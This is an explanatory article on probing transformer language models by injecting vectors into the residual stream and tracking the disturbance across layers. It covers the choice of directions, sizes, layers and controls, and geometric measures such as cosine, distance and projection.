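# Probing neural networks with injected inputs and tracked trajectories

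## What it means to inject an input and track its path

To inject an input and track its path, an experimenter gives a trained neural network a chosen input, or adds a vector (a list of numbers) partway through its computation, and records the network's internal state after every layer. The experimenter compares these states with those from a baseline run, which omits the injection. The technique has no founding paper or settled name. Researchers in interpretability (the study of how a network arrives at its outputs), dynamical systems and introspection in language models have each built versions of it, and much of the evidence is in recent preprints.

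In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) ran a fairly clean example on Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer language model from Meta. They gave the model a numbered list of bland sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly." While the model processed the list, they added the same vector to its internal state at every word of one sentence, without changing the text. The vector represented a concept such as "Dust", and they computed it by taking the model's internal state on a prompt containing that word and subtracting the average state for a set of unrelated words. Then they compared the disturbed run with the baseline run, layer by layer.

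The difference between the runs faded over the layers after the injection. The disturbed state turned back toward the direction of the baseline state, and the part of the difference along the injected vector shrank roughly exponentially. But in trials with the injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads (the components that carry information between words) in layer 3 increased their attention to the altered sentence more than to any other. When the experimenters asked the model which of ten sentences they had altered, it picked the right one up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. They could see both the strong effect at layer 3 and the later fading because they tracked the disturbance through the layers, rather than looking only at the answer or the last few layers.

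### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Llama is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) describes how each layer then computes an updated vector for every token from that token's previous vector and the vectors of the tokens before it. The vector a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, it has 4,096 numbers per token.

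A layer does not start from scratch, however. It adds its result to the vector that came in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at any depth it equals the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. In symbols, with h(l) for the stream that enters layer l and f for whatever that layer computes,

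h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l)).

This small equation already says a good deal about injections. Write d(l) for the displacement between the disturbed run and the baseline run at layer l. Subtracting one run's update from the other's gives

d(l+1) = d(l) + [f(h(l) + d(l)) − f(h(l))].

The bracket is the change in the layer's output caused by the disturbance. If the injected vector changed no later layer's output, all the brackets would be zero and the displacement would reach the end of the network unchanged. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about ordinary information, which persists in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. They saw hints that certain neurons and attention heads delete information by adding its negative. So when an injected vector shrinks, later layers have written something that partly cancels it.

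A disturbance can shrink relative to the residual stream without any layer correcting it. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, found that activations in Llama 3.1 8B grow in magnitude with depth. A displacement of constant size therefore becomes a smaller fraction of the stream, and the disturbed and baseline vectors come to point in nearly the same direction. This growth could partly explain why Hahami and colleagues saw the disturbed vector's direction return toward the baseline. It could not explain their other measurement, the shrinking component along the injected vector, which is the main evidence for their claim that the network attenuates the disturbance.

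The equations above treat the streams of all tokens together, but one token's stream can affect another's only through attention. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) checked this in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, using OLMo 3 32B, an open model with 64 layers. They held the text fixed, added the same vector to every token of one sentence at layer 6, and found a disturbance at later tokens that they had not touched. When they blocked all attention from the altered sentence to the rest of the text, that disturbance fell to exactly zero. They ran only a handful of trials, but that is enough to confirm that the code does what it should, because the architecture guarantees this result.

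### Depth as time

The residual update has the same form as a step of Euler's method, which approximates smooth motion by taking the current position, adding the velocity times a small time step, and repeating. With a time step of one, the formula is h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l)). This is why Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, among others, read depth as time and the forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) as a path through the space of activations. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) uses the same reading to study how a disturbance at one layer grows, shrinks or changes direction in later layers.

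The equivalence is formal. Fernando and Guitchounts concede that transformers have no inherent dynamics in time, unlike recurrent networks, which apply one rule repeatedly. Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so a path through 32 layers follows 32 different rules, once each. Researchers can still measure lengths and angles along such a path, but words like "attractor" need more caution because they usually describe where a system settles when the same rule keeps running.

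The number of points on the path is partly a choice. A layer has two halves, attention followed by a feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the stream before each half, so each path through their 32-layer model has 64 points.

### Three different things called a trajectory

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, distinguish two kinds of trajectory. A vertical trajectory follows one token's state through the layers within a single forward pass. A horizontal trajectory follows the newest token's state at a fixed layer as the model generates text.

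The vertical and horizontal paths can look quite different for the same kind of injection. Jaca and colleagues added very small random vectors to the input embeddings of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Vertically, from layer to layer, the disturbance grew fast in the first few layers, levelled off through the middle of the network and shrank again near the end. Horizontally, from token to token, most pairs of disturbed and undisturbed runs changed very little relative to each other at first. They chose identical tokens, and the distance between them sometimes fell. Once they chose different tokens, they separated abruptly. Because generation reduces the whole state to a single token and feeds that token back in, while the vertical path has no such bottleneck, a result about one kind of path is weak evidence about the other.

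In its third sense, "trajectory" means a curve made of many inputs. For example, a researcher can send a few hundred vectors spaced around a circle through the network and see how the circle changes at each layer. This tracks the shape of the whole set, since a single input is a point and has no shape.

Damirchi and colleagues combine the two axes by joining every token's layer-to-layer steps into one sequence. A 20-token text in a 32-layer model becomes a sequence of 640 steps, which returns to the first layer at each new token. Unless otherwise noted, "trajectory" below means the vertical kind, the ordered sequence of activations that one input produces from the first layer to the last.

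### The tools that already exist

Tracking an injected input is worth doing only if it adds something to four established techniques, two that only observe the network and two that intervene in it.

A probing classifier observes. It is a small model trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier at each of many layers in image-recognition networks, and suggested thinking of them as thermometers, which take readings all over the system without affecting it. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the classifiers' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block, almost without a reversal on the way. A good reading tells you that the information is there in a simple form, and the network may still make no use of it. Rubin and colleagues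 trained such a classifier to pick out the altered sentence, and at an early stage of OLMo's training it was right 98.3% of the time while the model's own answers were at chance. (Many papers shorten the name to "probe", which is a pity in this context, because an injected input is also a probe in the everyday sense.)

The logit lens is another way to observe activations, and it needs no training. A language model ends with a fixed map that turns the last activation into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. In *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) applied that map to the middle layers of GPT-2 and found readable guesses there. For example, after "model with 175", one guess partway up was "million". The method works because each layer adds to the stream instead of rewriting it, which tends to keep the vectors of different layers in the same coordinates. nostalgebraist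 warns that the lens shows only some of what the activations contain. Hahami and colleagues used the lens to track the answer across layers in a simpler version of their task with five sentences. After an injection at layer 2, the injected vector faded over the same layers in which the lens became more accurate, giving the right sentence 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20.

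Activation patching intervenes on a model by replacing an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs the second with one chosen activation overwritten by the saved one, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" toward "Paris". The experimenter then repeats this for other layers and components. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, describes the method as two prompts and three forward passes, because it also counts an ordinary run of the second prompt for comparison. If only one of the prompts produces the behavior under study, copying an activation from that run into the other tests whether the activation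 is enough to restore the behavior, and copying in the opposite direction tests whether the behavior depends on it. In both cases the experimenter normally measures the effect at the output. The literature also calls the method causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation, with slight differences in meaning.

Steering also intervenes on a model's activations, but it adds a vector to them, whereas patching replaces them. The aim is usually to change what the model writes. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses a vector that leads from one emotion to another. It adds this vector at three chosen layers, for all tokens and at every step of generation. Hahami and colleagues took the same operation from the steering literature, but restricted it to one sentence and then looked at what happened inside the model.

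### Recording the path and choosing the input

An experimenter can inject an input without tracking its path. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes a sensitivity test that adds a random vector, one hundredth as long as the activation, at some layer, measures how much the output logits change, and averages over ten random directions. The test gives one number for each injection layer and doesn't record what happens between that layer and the output.

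A study can also track a path without injecting anything. Damirchi and colleagues run ordinary benchmark questions, record how each token's activation changes from layer to layer, and train a classifier on those changes to tell right answers from wrong ones. They report that it transfers to new datasets better than linear probing classifiers do. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) also uses layer-to-layer motion but argues that motion alone does not fully determine the computation. For example, two runs can take identical steps from different starting points.

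Some experiments both inject an input and track its path. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studies steering vectors trained separately for different layers of a reasoning model. The experimenters injected a vector at an early layer, followed the resulting shift through the network, and found it nearly perpendicular to the later layers' own steering vectors. The early vector therefore does not turn into the later ones as it travels up the network. The output alone could hardly have shown this, because vectors at different layers can improve the same answers in different ways.

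*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) describes an experiment on a diffusion language model, which writes by refining a whole draft over many steps. The experimenters injected a vector at layer 6 to shift the model's internal estimate of how far the refinement had progressed, then read that estimate at deeper layers with probing classifiers. By the final blocks, the readings were almost back to normal, except after the most extreme injections. This is good evidence that the estimate recovered, but weaker evidence about the injection's other effects on the activations, which could persist in directions the classifiers do not read.

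Whether recording the path helps and whether choosing the input helps are separate questions that can have different answers. To test whether recording the path helps, we keep the inputs fixed and check whether the whole sequence of activations reveals anything that the best single layer, or the output, does not. To test whether choosing the input helps, we keep the measurement fixed and compare the chosen injection with ordinary text or a random vector of the same size. Activation patching, for example, depends entirely on a well-chosen intervention, but people usually do it without recording a path.

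## Choosing what to inject and where

An ordinary text or image is the safest thing to inject because the network really produces every activation along its path, so the path shows how the network handles that input. It is hard to learn much by comparing the paths of two unrelated texts, because the texts differ in many ways. If two texts differ by only one word, any difference between their paths must come from that edit, although an edit to one thing often changes others too. The experimenter knows the shape of a curve of inputs in advance, so they can see whether a layer bends, stretches or flattens it.

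Adding a vector at a middle layer gives the most control. The input text stays the same, so it can't explain any difference between the disturbed run and the baseline run, and the experimenter can set the vector's direction, size, layer and token positions separately. However, the resulting activation may be one that no text would produce. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, tried a compromise on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. They mixed three real activations in varying proportions and measured how the output changed across the mixtures, though the mixtures may well still be activations that no text would produce.

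### Choosing a direction

The easiest direction to make is an isotropic random one, meaning every direction is equally likely. The experimenter draws each coordinate of a vector z from a standard normal distribution and divides by the length, v = z/|z|. Random vectors show what a disturbance of a given size does when it carries no meaning. Rubin and colleagues used them in half of their prompted trials.

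Isotropic random vectors are a rather weak control. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, while an isotropic vector spreads its length evenly over all of them. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, compared isotropic vectors with random vectors that had the same covariance as real activations. At equal length, the covariance-matched vectors changed the model's output more. So if a concept vector has a stronger effect than an isotropic vector, that may be only because it looks more like a real activation.

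Lee and Heimersheim built their better control either by subtracting one real activation from another or by doing the same with two vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. The two versions had nearly the same effect. Subtraction is useful because it removes what all activations have in common. If an activation is roughly a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of feature directions, the offset cancels and only a mixture of feature directions remains.

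The two activations that define a direction should both come from inputs other than the one under test. Heimersheim and Mendel instead used directions from the activation under test toward another activation. A step in such a direction adds some of the other activation and removes some of the original. Lee and Heimersheim found that directions that remove some of the original activation changed the output more than directions that don't. Heimersheim later added a note to the post with Mendel, saying that this removal may largely explain one of its two main results.

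Principal components are the directions along which a set of recorded activations varies most, each perpendicular to the others. They needn't correspond to any concept, and they are a good way to test whether the network responds specially to a direction just because its activations vary a lot there. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, computed them from 10,000 five-token snippets of web text and used them as controls.

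For a direction that does stand for a concept, the usual recipe is a contrastive mean difference. The experimenter writes pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", records the activation h for each prompt at the chosen layer, and averages the differences over P pairs:

d = (1/P) Σ [h(s⁺) − h(s⁻)].

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used at least 30 pairs per concept and made 33 such directions, for concepts like gender and wealth and for natural and programming languages. Averaging matters because each difference also reflects incidental features of its own sentence, which tend to cancel out in the average.

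A simpler method needs no pairs. The experimenter subtracts the average activation over other words from the activation for the chosen word, as Hahami and colleagues did for "Dust". Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations of Anthropic's Claude models on "Tell me about {word}", just before the reply. Reversing a he-minus-she vector gives a she-minus-he vector, but reversing a "bread minus the average word" vector gives one with no obvious meaning. Lindsey cautions that concept vectors may carry meanings besides the intended one, and this applies to vectors made by either method.

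The random-difference direction uses the contrastive formula on pairs drawn at random:

d = (1/P) Σ [h(s) − h(s′)], with s and s′ unrelated.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made 40 control directions, each by averaging the activation differences of 30 pairs that share no concept, and call them their most stringent control. Because these directions are built from real activations, they have the covariance of real activations. They were also averaged in the same way as the contrastive directions, but they represent no shared concept. If a contrastive direction behaves differently from these controls, the shared concept is a good explanation, unlike covariance or the method of construction.

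The control is slightly flawed because the contrastive prompts were short sentences written by a language model, while the random pairs came from web text. An experimenter could fix this by using the contrastive pairs themselves as the control and reversing exactly half of them before averaging, which cancels the shared concept but keeps the text the same.

A sparse autoencoder supplies candidate directions without needing a list of concepts. It is a small network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which are stored as the columns of its decoder matrix. The researcher still has to choose among thousands of columns. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the 33 most active ones in their web text, whereas Lee and Heimersheim picked columns that were active elsewhere but not in the text at hand. Injecting an active column strengthens something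 already present, while injecting an inactive one introduces something new. Heimersheim and Mendel worry that an autoencoder may find a direction because a concept is common in the data, even if the model doesn't use it.

Finally, the experimenter can search for directions with a large effect. MELBO, which Mack and Turner (2024) introduced in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, does this without labels by adjusting a vector of fixed length until it changes a later layer's activations as much as possible. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* describes a related method that needs less compute. It uses the directions that the Jacobian between two layers stretches most, and the paper reports steering results close to MELBO's.

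Because the search selects for a large effect, finding one from an optimized direction is not a discovery. The experimenter needs to test the direction with a different measurement, or at least on different prompts. The direction also isn't unique. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, a forum post, starts from one MELBO vector and finds hundreds of mutually perpendicular ones with similar effects on behavior.

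### Addition and rotation

Plain addition replaces the activation h with

h + α r v,

where v has length one, r is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and α is the strength. Rubin and colleagues took r to be the median length over the sentence tokens of one undisturbed prompt. With α = 1, the injected vector is as long as a typical activation.

Norm-matched rotation turns the activation toward d by an angle θ and keeps its length:

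h(θ) = cos(θ) h + sin(θ) |h| d⊥/|d⊥|,

where d⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to h.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let h = (6, 8), which has length 10, let r = 10, and inject along v = (1, 0) with α = 0.5, so that the injection has size 5. Adding it gives (11, 8), which is 36% longer than h and points 17° away from it. Subtracting it gives (1, 8), which is 19% shorter than h and points 30° away. If the network reacts more strongly to the subtraction, the experimenter can't tell whether the sign, the angle or the length is responsible.

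For the rotation, the part of v perpendicular to h is (0.64, −0.48), or (0.8, −0.6) once scaled to length one. A turn of 30° gives

0.866 × (6, 8) + 0.5 × 10 × (0.8, −0.6) = (9.2, 3.9),

which has length 10. Turning 30° the other way gives (1.2, 9.9), also of length 10. Each result lies 5.2 from the original, about as far as the additions moved it, and now the two signs are comparable.

In a real model, with thousands of coordinates, an isotropic random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given activation, so adding it and subtracting it change the activation's length and angle by about the same amount. Addition still changes both direction and length at once. At α = 1, an activation of typical length turns by 45° and becomes 1.4 times as long. At α = 4, the strength in the main experiment by Rubin and colleagues, it turns by 76° and becomes 4.1 times as long.

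Rotation has its own drawback, because it removes some of the original activation. The original keeps 87% of its weight at 30° and only half at 60°. This is the same kind of erasure that spoiled the earlier comparison on GPT-2. But the loss at a fixed angle is the same for every direction, so comparisons at that angle remain fair. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated their contrastive experiments with plain addition, and their main result held. This check takes little work and is worth copying.

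Some methods that preserve length don't control the angle. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) includes a version that adds the vector and then rescales the sum to the original length. In the example above, this would restore the original lengths but still turn the activations by 17° and 30°. Rotating every activation to the same final alignment with d also turns them by different angles. To reach a cosine of 0.8, an activation that starts at 0.6 turns by 16°, and one that starts perpendicular turns by 53°. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) therefore gives each token a target that depends on its existing alignment. This makes sense for steering because it limits side effects, but experimenters measuring a response usually don't want the dose to depend on the token.

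### How large an injection

An injection's size can be compared with the typical length r or with the typical distance between two real activations. The distance is easier to interpret, because an injection of that size moves the activation about as far as replacing it with an unrelated one would. Lee and Heimersheim measured an average distance of 81.6 at layer 6 of GPT-2 small and varied the size of their injections from 0 to 101. Strengths from different papers are often not comparable. Lindsey multiplies the concept vector itself by the strength, so a strength of 4 there produces an injection of a different size from a strength of 4 in the work of Rubin and colleagues.

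Very large injected vectors reach the end of the network almost intact because of normalization. A transformer rescales the stream to a standard length before attention and again before the feed-forward network, so each half-layer's output has roughly its usual size however long the stream has become. Adding that output to an enormous stream barely changes the stream's direction. The last normalization then removes the extra length.

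The survival of a huge injection doesn't show that the network preserves it. A flat response at large sizes isn't evidence of resistance either. If v is perpendicular to h, raising α from 10 to 100 only increases the activation's angle from h from 84° to 89°, so later layers receive almost the same input after normalization. Normalization also limits what reaches other tokens, because attention works on the rescaled vectors. If later tokens attend little to the altered position, the model may continue the text sensibly even after a very large injection.

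Rubin and colleagues caution, about their own comparisons between training stages, that even moderate injections of equal length may not disrupt the network equally. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the response at the output could vary by a factor of about 70 between directions. They had planned to use one response threshold for all directions but dropped it because the weakest directions never reached it and the strongest crossed it almost at once. Sweeping over sizes avoids making the experiment depend on one value.

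### Which layer and which tokens

Injecting at an early layer leaves more layers in which to track the effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim injected at layer 2 and measured at the second-to-last layer, avoiding the last because it behaves atypically. Injecting at layers 5, 10 and 20 gave the same main result.

Other results depend heavily on the layer. With an injection of strength 4, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model picked out the altered sentence 89.6% of the time when Rubin and colleagues injected at layer 0, and 37.7% of the time when they injected at layer 6. If they had tried only layer 6, they might have concluded that the model was bad at the task. They chose the better setting after seeing the results of the sweep, so the 89.6% figure comes from a favorable case.

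Lindsey found that two of the behaviors were most sensitive to injection about two-thirds of the way through Claude Opus 4.1, and another slightly past the middle. But Lindsey built each concept vector at the layer where it was injected, so a weak effect at some layer could mean either that later layers make little use of the concept there or that the vector represented it poorly. Injecting random-difference directions in the same sweep would help by showing how sensitive each layer is to disturbances in general.

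The token positions chosen for injection determine where the disturbance can spread. An injection at only the last token stays in one residual stream because there are no later tokens for it to reach. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did this by default. Rubin and colleagues instead injected into an earlier sentence, so attention could carry the disturbance to later tokens. They injected into the sentence's own words but not its label, "SENTENCE 4:".

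In Lindsey's main experiment, the concept vector was injected from just before the question through the end of the model's reply. This is reasonable for testing what a model reports, but it can't show how long a disturbance lasts, because the vector is added again at every new token. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word as the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Injecting that word's concept before the inserted reply made the model more likely to accept the word as its own. Injecting it afterward, during the question, did not have a similar effect. The later injection is a good control because it uses the same vector and changes only the position.

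### When the network would never produce the state

Control over an injection is of little use if the injection puts the network in a state from which we can learn nothing about its normal operation. This is easy to do by accident. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both on the edge of the disc, gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives this argument and also measures the problem in real models. Mean-difference vectors, sparse-autoencoder reconstructions and learned swaps between runs all produced sets of activations that differed measurably from the natural ones.

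Some of these departures are harmless because they lie in directions that don't affect later layers. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs. Their smallest example has four input numbers and three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its total is positive. The class-A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the class-B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit computes the sum of the first two numbers minus the sum of the last two, which is never positive for these inputs.

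The mean difference from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now outputs A, as intended. But this output comes from the third unit, which no natural input activates. Its total is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, while the two units that normally signal class A stay at zero.

Matching the length and covariance of real activations reduces the risk, but it doesn't make an activation natural. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that activations built from autoencoder directions to match the statistical and geometric properties of real ones still lacked the plateaus that surround real activations. Being close to natural activations also doesn't guarantee that an intervention works through a genuine mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways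 in four language models so that they knew which interventions depended on those pathways. On a task about gendered pronouns, interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than those that succeeded genuinely.

Patching in a whole activation from another run is a stronger reply, because the network did produce that vector, though not alongside these tokens. Liu and Chen tested this in models without planted pathways. They held later neurons within the range seen in natural runs with the same answer and measured how much of the decision disappeared. No successful full patch depended mainly on out-of-range activity, and at most 0.2% of successful mean-difference injections did, although they scaled some of these to five times the original difference. These results are reassuring for simple grammatical tasks in models of up to 7 billion parameters.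 They are weaker evidence about pathways in which every neuron stays in its usual range and only the combination is unusual, because the test caught at most 2.6% of those when Liu and Chen planted them.

Optimized directions deserve more suspicion. When Liu and Chen trained a direction to produce the expected answer in models with easily visible planted pathways, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task went mainly through those pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty for unusual activity in later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5%, but modestly lowered the success rate. MELBO has a different objective, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it also rewards an effect regardless of how it is produced.

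Sweeping the injection's size shows whether an effect begins while the activation is still within its usual spread. Such an effect is more likely to matter in normal use than one that appears only far outside that spread. The sweep should also cover several contexts, because Grant and colleagues show that the same injection can look harmless in one context and change the answer in another.

How much this matters depends on the claim. Testing whether a network can damp a strange disturbance requires injecting one, but anyone claiming that the network uses the same mechanism on ordinary text needs the controls above, and preferably evidence from ordinary text.

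### What to fix before the first run

An experimenter should write down the following in advance:

- The claim, and whether it concerns normal operation or only the response to a disturbance.
- The model version, the base texts and the baseline run. An injection of size zero should reproduce the baseline.
- The recipe for the direction, including its source texts, layer and token, and a set of random-difference directions made from the same number of pairs.
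- Addition or rotation, with the other as a check on part of the data.
- The unit of size and the full range of the sweep, alongside the typical distance between real activations.
- The injection layer, the exact token positions, and whether the injection continues while the model generates text.
- The layers and quantities to record, including how often later neurons leave their natural range.
- Which data will serve to choose the best setting, and which separate data will serve to report the result.

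## Measuring the path across layers

A recorded run gives one activation per layer for each token, written h(0), h(1), …, h(N). Each activation has thousands of numbers, so experimenters summarize the path with a few lengths and angles. Some of these measures can mislead on transformers, because the residual stream grows in magnitude with depth and a few of its coordinates can be very large.

### One run

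Most measures of a single run start from the step, which is the displacement between successive layers:

s(l) = h(l+1) − h(l).

In a transformer, this is exactly what the layer adds to the residual stream. Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, use three measures built from it. The path length is the sum of the step lengths, Σ |s(l)|. The length-to-chord ratio divides the path length by the chord, the straight-line distance between the first and last states:

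R = Σ |s(l)| / |h(N) − h(0)|.

A straight path has R = 1. The turning angle is the angle between two successive steps:

θ(l) = arccos[ s(l−1) · s(l) / (|s(l−1)| |s(l)|) ].

At 0° a layer continues in the direction of the previous layer, at 90° it moves at right angles to that direction, and at 180° it moves straight back.

Suppose a network's state has two coordinates and passes through (1, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 3). The steps are (1, 1) and (0, 2), with lengths 1.41 and 2, so the path length is 3.41. The chord from the first state to the last has length 3.16, so R = 3.41/3.16 = 1.08. The turning angle between the two steps is 45°.

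A fourth measure, the cosine between adjacent layers, uses the states instead of the steps:

h(l) · h(l+1) / (|h(l)| |h(l+1)|).

In the example, the cosine between adjacent layers is 0.89 and then 0.87, so the state turns by 27° and then 30°. In a real transformer the cosine is often close to 1 because each layer changes the state only slightly. If a step is a tenth as long as the state and perpendicular to it, the cosine is 0.995 whichever perpendicular direction the step takes. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024) documents a similar effect. The map from one layer's activations to the next looked almost perfectly linear in every model tested, but much less so after the experimenters subtracted the previous layer's activations. They attribute this partly to how little each layer adds. A high cosine between adjacent layers is therefore good evidence that the updates are small, but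 not that the path is straight.

R also needs careful interpretation because it depends on depth. A path of N equal steps at right angles to one another has R = √N, which is 3.5 for 12 steps and 5.7 for 32. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so random steps would produce a large R and turning angles near 90°. Any claim about curvature therefore needs a null model.

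A few long steps can also determine R almost entirely. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) uses a variant, the line-shape score, that first rescales every step to length one. In the example, the two steps have similar lengths, so the score is again 1.08.

### The units of each coordinate

Multiplying the second coordinate by ten changes the states to (1, 0), (2, 10) and (2, 30), reduces the turning angle from 45° to about 6°, and lowers R to 1.001. Multiplying the first coordinate by ten instead raises the angle to 84°. In a plain residual network without normalization, an engineer could make either change and adjust the weights that read and write that coordinate, which would change the path's shape but keep the outputs exactly the same.

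Rotating the coordinates doesn't distort measurements of the path, since it preserves every length and angle, but stretching some directions relative to others does. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) computes all its measures in the full activation space, and still lists dependence on coordinates as a limitation.

Training can stretch the coordinates in this way. Many transformers have massive activations, which means a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest values reach around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. When a model has such large values in its middle layers, one or two principal components explain 50–90% of the variance in those layers.

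Suppose one coordinate jumps from 0 to 8,000 at an early layer and stays there, while all the other movement adds up to 500. The path is then almost a single step, so R is at most 1.06. If the last layer returns the coordinate to 0, R exceeds 30. Neither value reflects how the other few thousand coordinates move. The early, lasting jump is realistic, since *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes massive activations that appear in early layers of several transformers and then persist through the residual stream. The line-shape score limits how much the jump counts, but the turning angles next to the jump still depend almost entirely on that one coordinate.

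This matters because the network doesn't necessarily rely most on the large coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, tested this in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four language models with 768 coordinates per token. They first measured how much each coordinate contributed to the cosine between random pairs of tokens. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied at least 99% of the average cosine. After they removed one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the original ones. They then set coordinates to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated the cosine did not have a dominant effect on the predictions, although the mismatch was milder in BERT. Roughly the same was true of Euclidean distance, so switching from angles to distances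 doesn't solve the problem.

Their remedy is to standardize each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A blunter remedy is to delete the coordinates that cause the problem. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) does this for two Gemma 3 models, where these coordinates had inflated the cosine between vectors for negation in different languages.

Standardizing each layer with its own averages and deviations can complicate measuring steps between layers. The difference between two layers is then no longer just a rescaled version of what the layer added, because it also includes the changes in averages and units. Using one set of scales for all layers avoids this. Separate scales are less of a problem when comparing two runs at the same layer, because both runs are standardized in the same way.

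### Two runs

Let h(l) be the baseline run, h′(l) the disturbed run and d(l) = h′(l) − h(l) the displacement between them at layer l. There are four basic measures:

- the distance, |d(l)|
- the cosine, h′(l) · h(l) / (|h′(l)| |h(l)|)
- the norm ratio, |h′(l)| / |h(l)|
- the projection on the injected direction, p(l) = d(l) · v / |v|, where v is the injected vector.

Hahami and colleagues tracked the last three in Llama and counted a cosine that returns toward 1 as a sign of recovery. But growth of the stream alone can produce that return. For example, suppose the baseline activation has length 10 and the injection adds a perpendicular vector of length 5. The cosine is 10/√125 = 0.894. If later layers leave the disturbance unchanged but add to the baseline until it has length 100, the cosine rises to 100/√10,025 = 0.999.

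Compare this with a network that really does remove the disturbance, shrinking it from 5 to 0.5 while the baseline stays at 10:

| Measure | At the injection | After dilution | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline length | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Distance | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Projection on v | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Cosine | 0.894 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Norm ratio | 1.118 | 1.001 | 1.001 |

The cosine and the norm ratio are identical in the last two columns. This is true in general, not only for perpendicular disturbances. If c is the cosine and ρ the norm ratio, the law of cosines gives

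|d| / |h| = √(1 + ρ² − 2ρc).

Together they determine the size of the disturbance relative to the stream, but not its absolute size. Distinguishing dilution from correction requires the distance and the projection.

Real growth rates are large enough for this to matter. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL between layers 5 and 41, which multiplies the stream's length by 4.9. A perpendicular disturbance half as long as the stream at layer 5 would start with a cosine of 0.894 and reach 0.995 at layer 41, even if no layer corrected it. Their favored explanation, offered as a guess, is that normalization makes it hard for a layer to cancel an old feature but easy to overshadow it with a larger one. They also found models in which the stream gets shorter at some layers, where an unchanged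 disturbance would seem to grow rather than shrink.

The cosine is still a fair guide to how much a disturbance affects later layers. Those layers read a normalized stream, so a disturbance that has gone from half the baseline's length to a twentieth of it has less effect on what they compute. But the cosine can't establish that any layer acted against the disturbance.

The projection also misses any part of the disturbance outside the injected direction. Suppose the distance stays at 5 while the projection falls from 5 to 3. The part of d(l) outside the injected direction then has length √(25 − 9) = 4, so the disturbance is as large as before but has mostly moved into other directions. A falling projection shows that the injected component faded, but the distance is needed to tell whether the whole disturbance did. Hahami and colleagues did not include the distance among their three measures.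 Both are worth plotting, along with the baseline's length.

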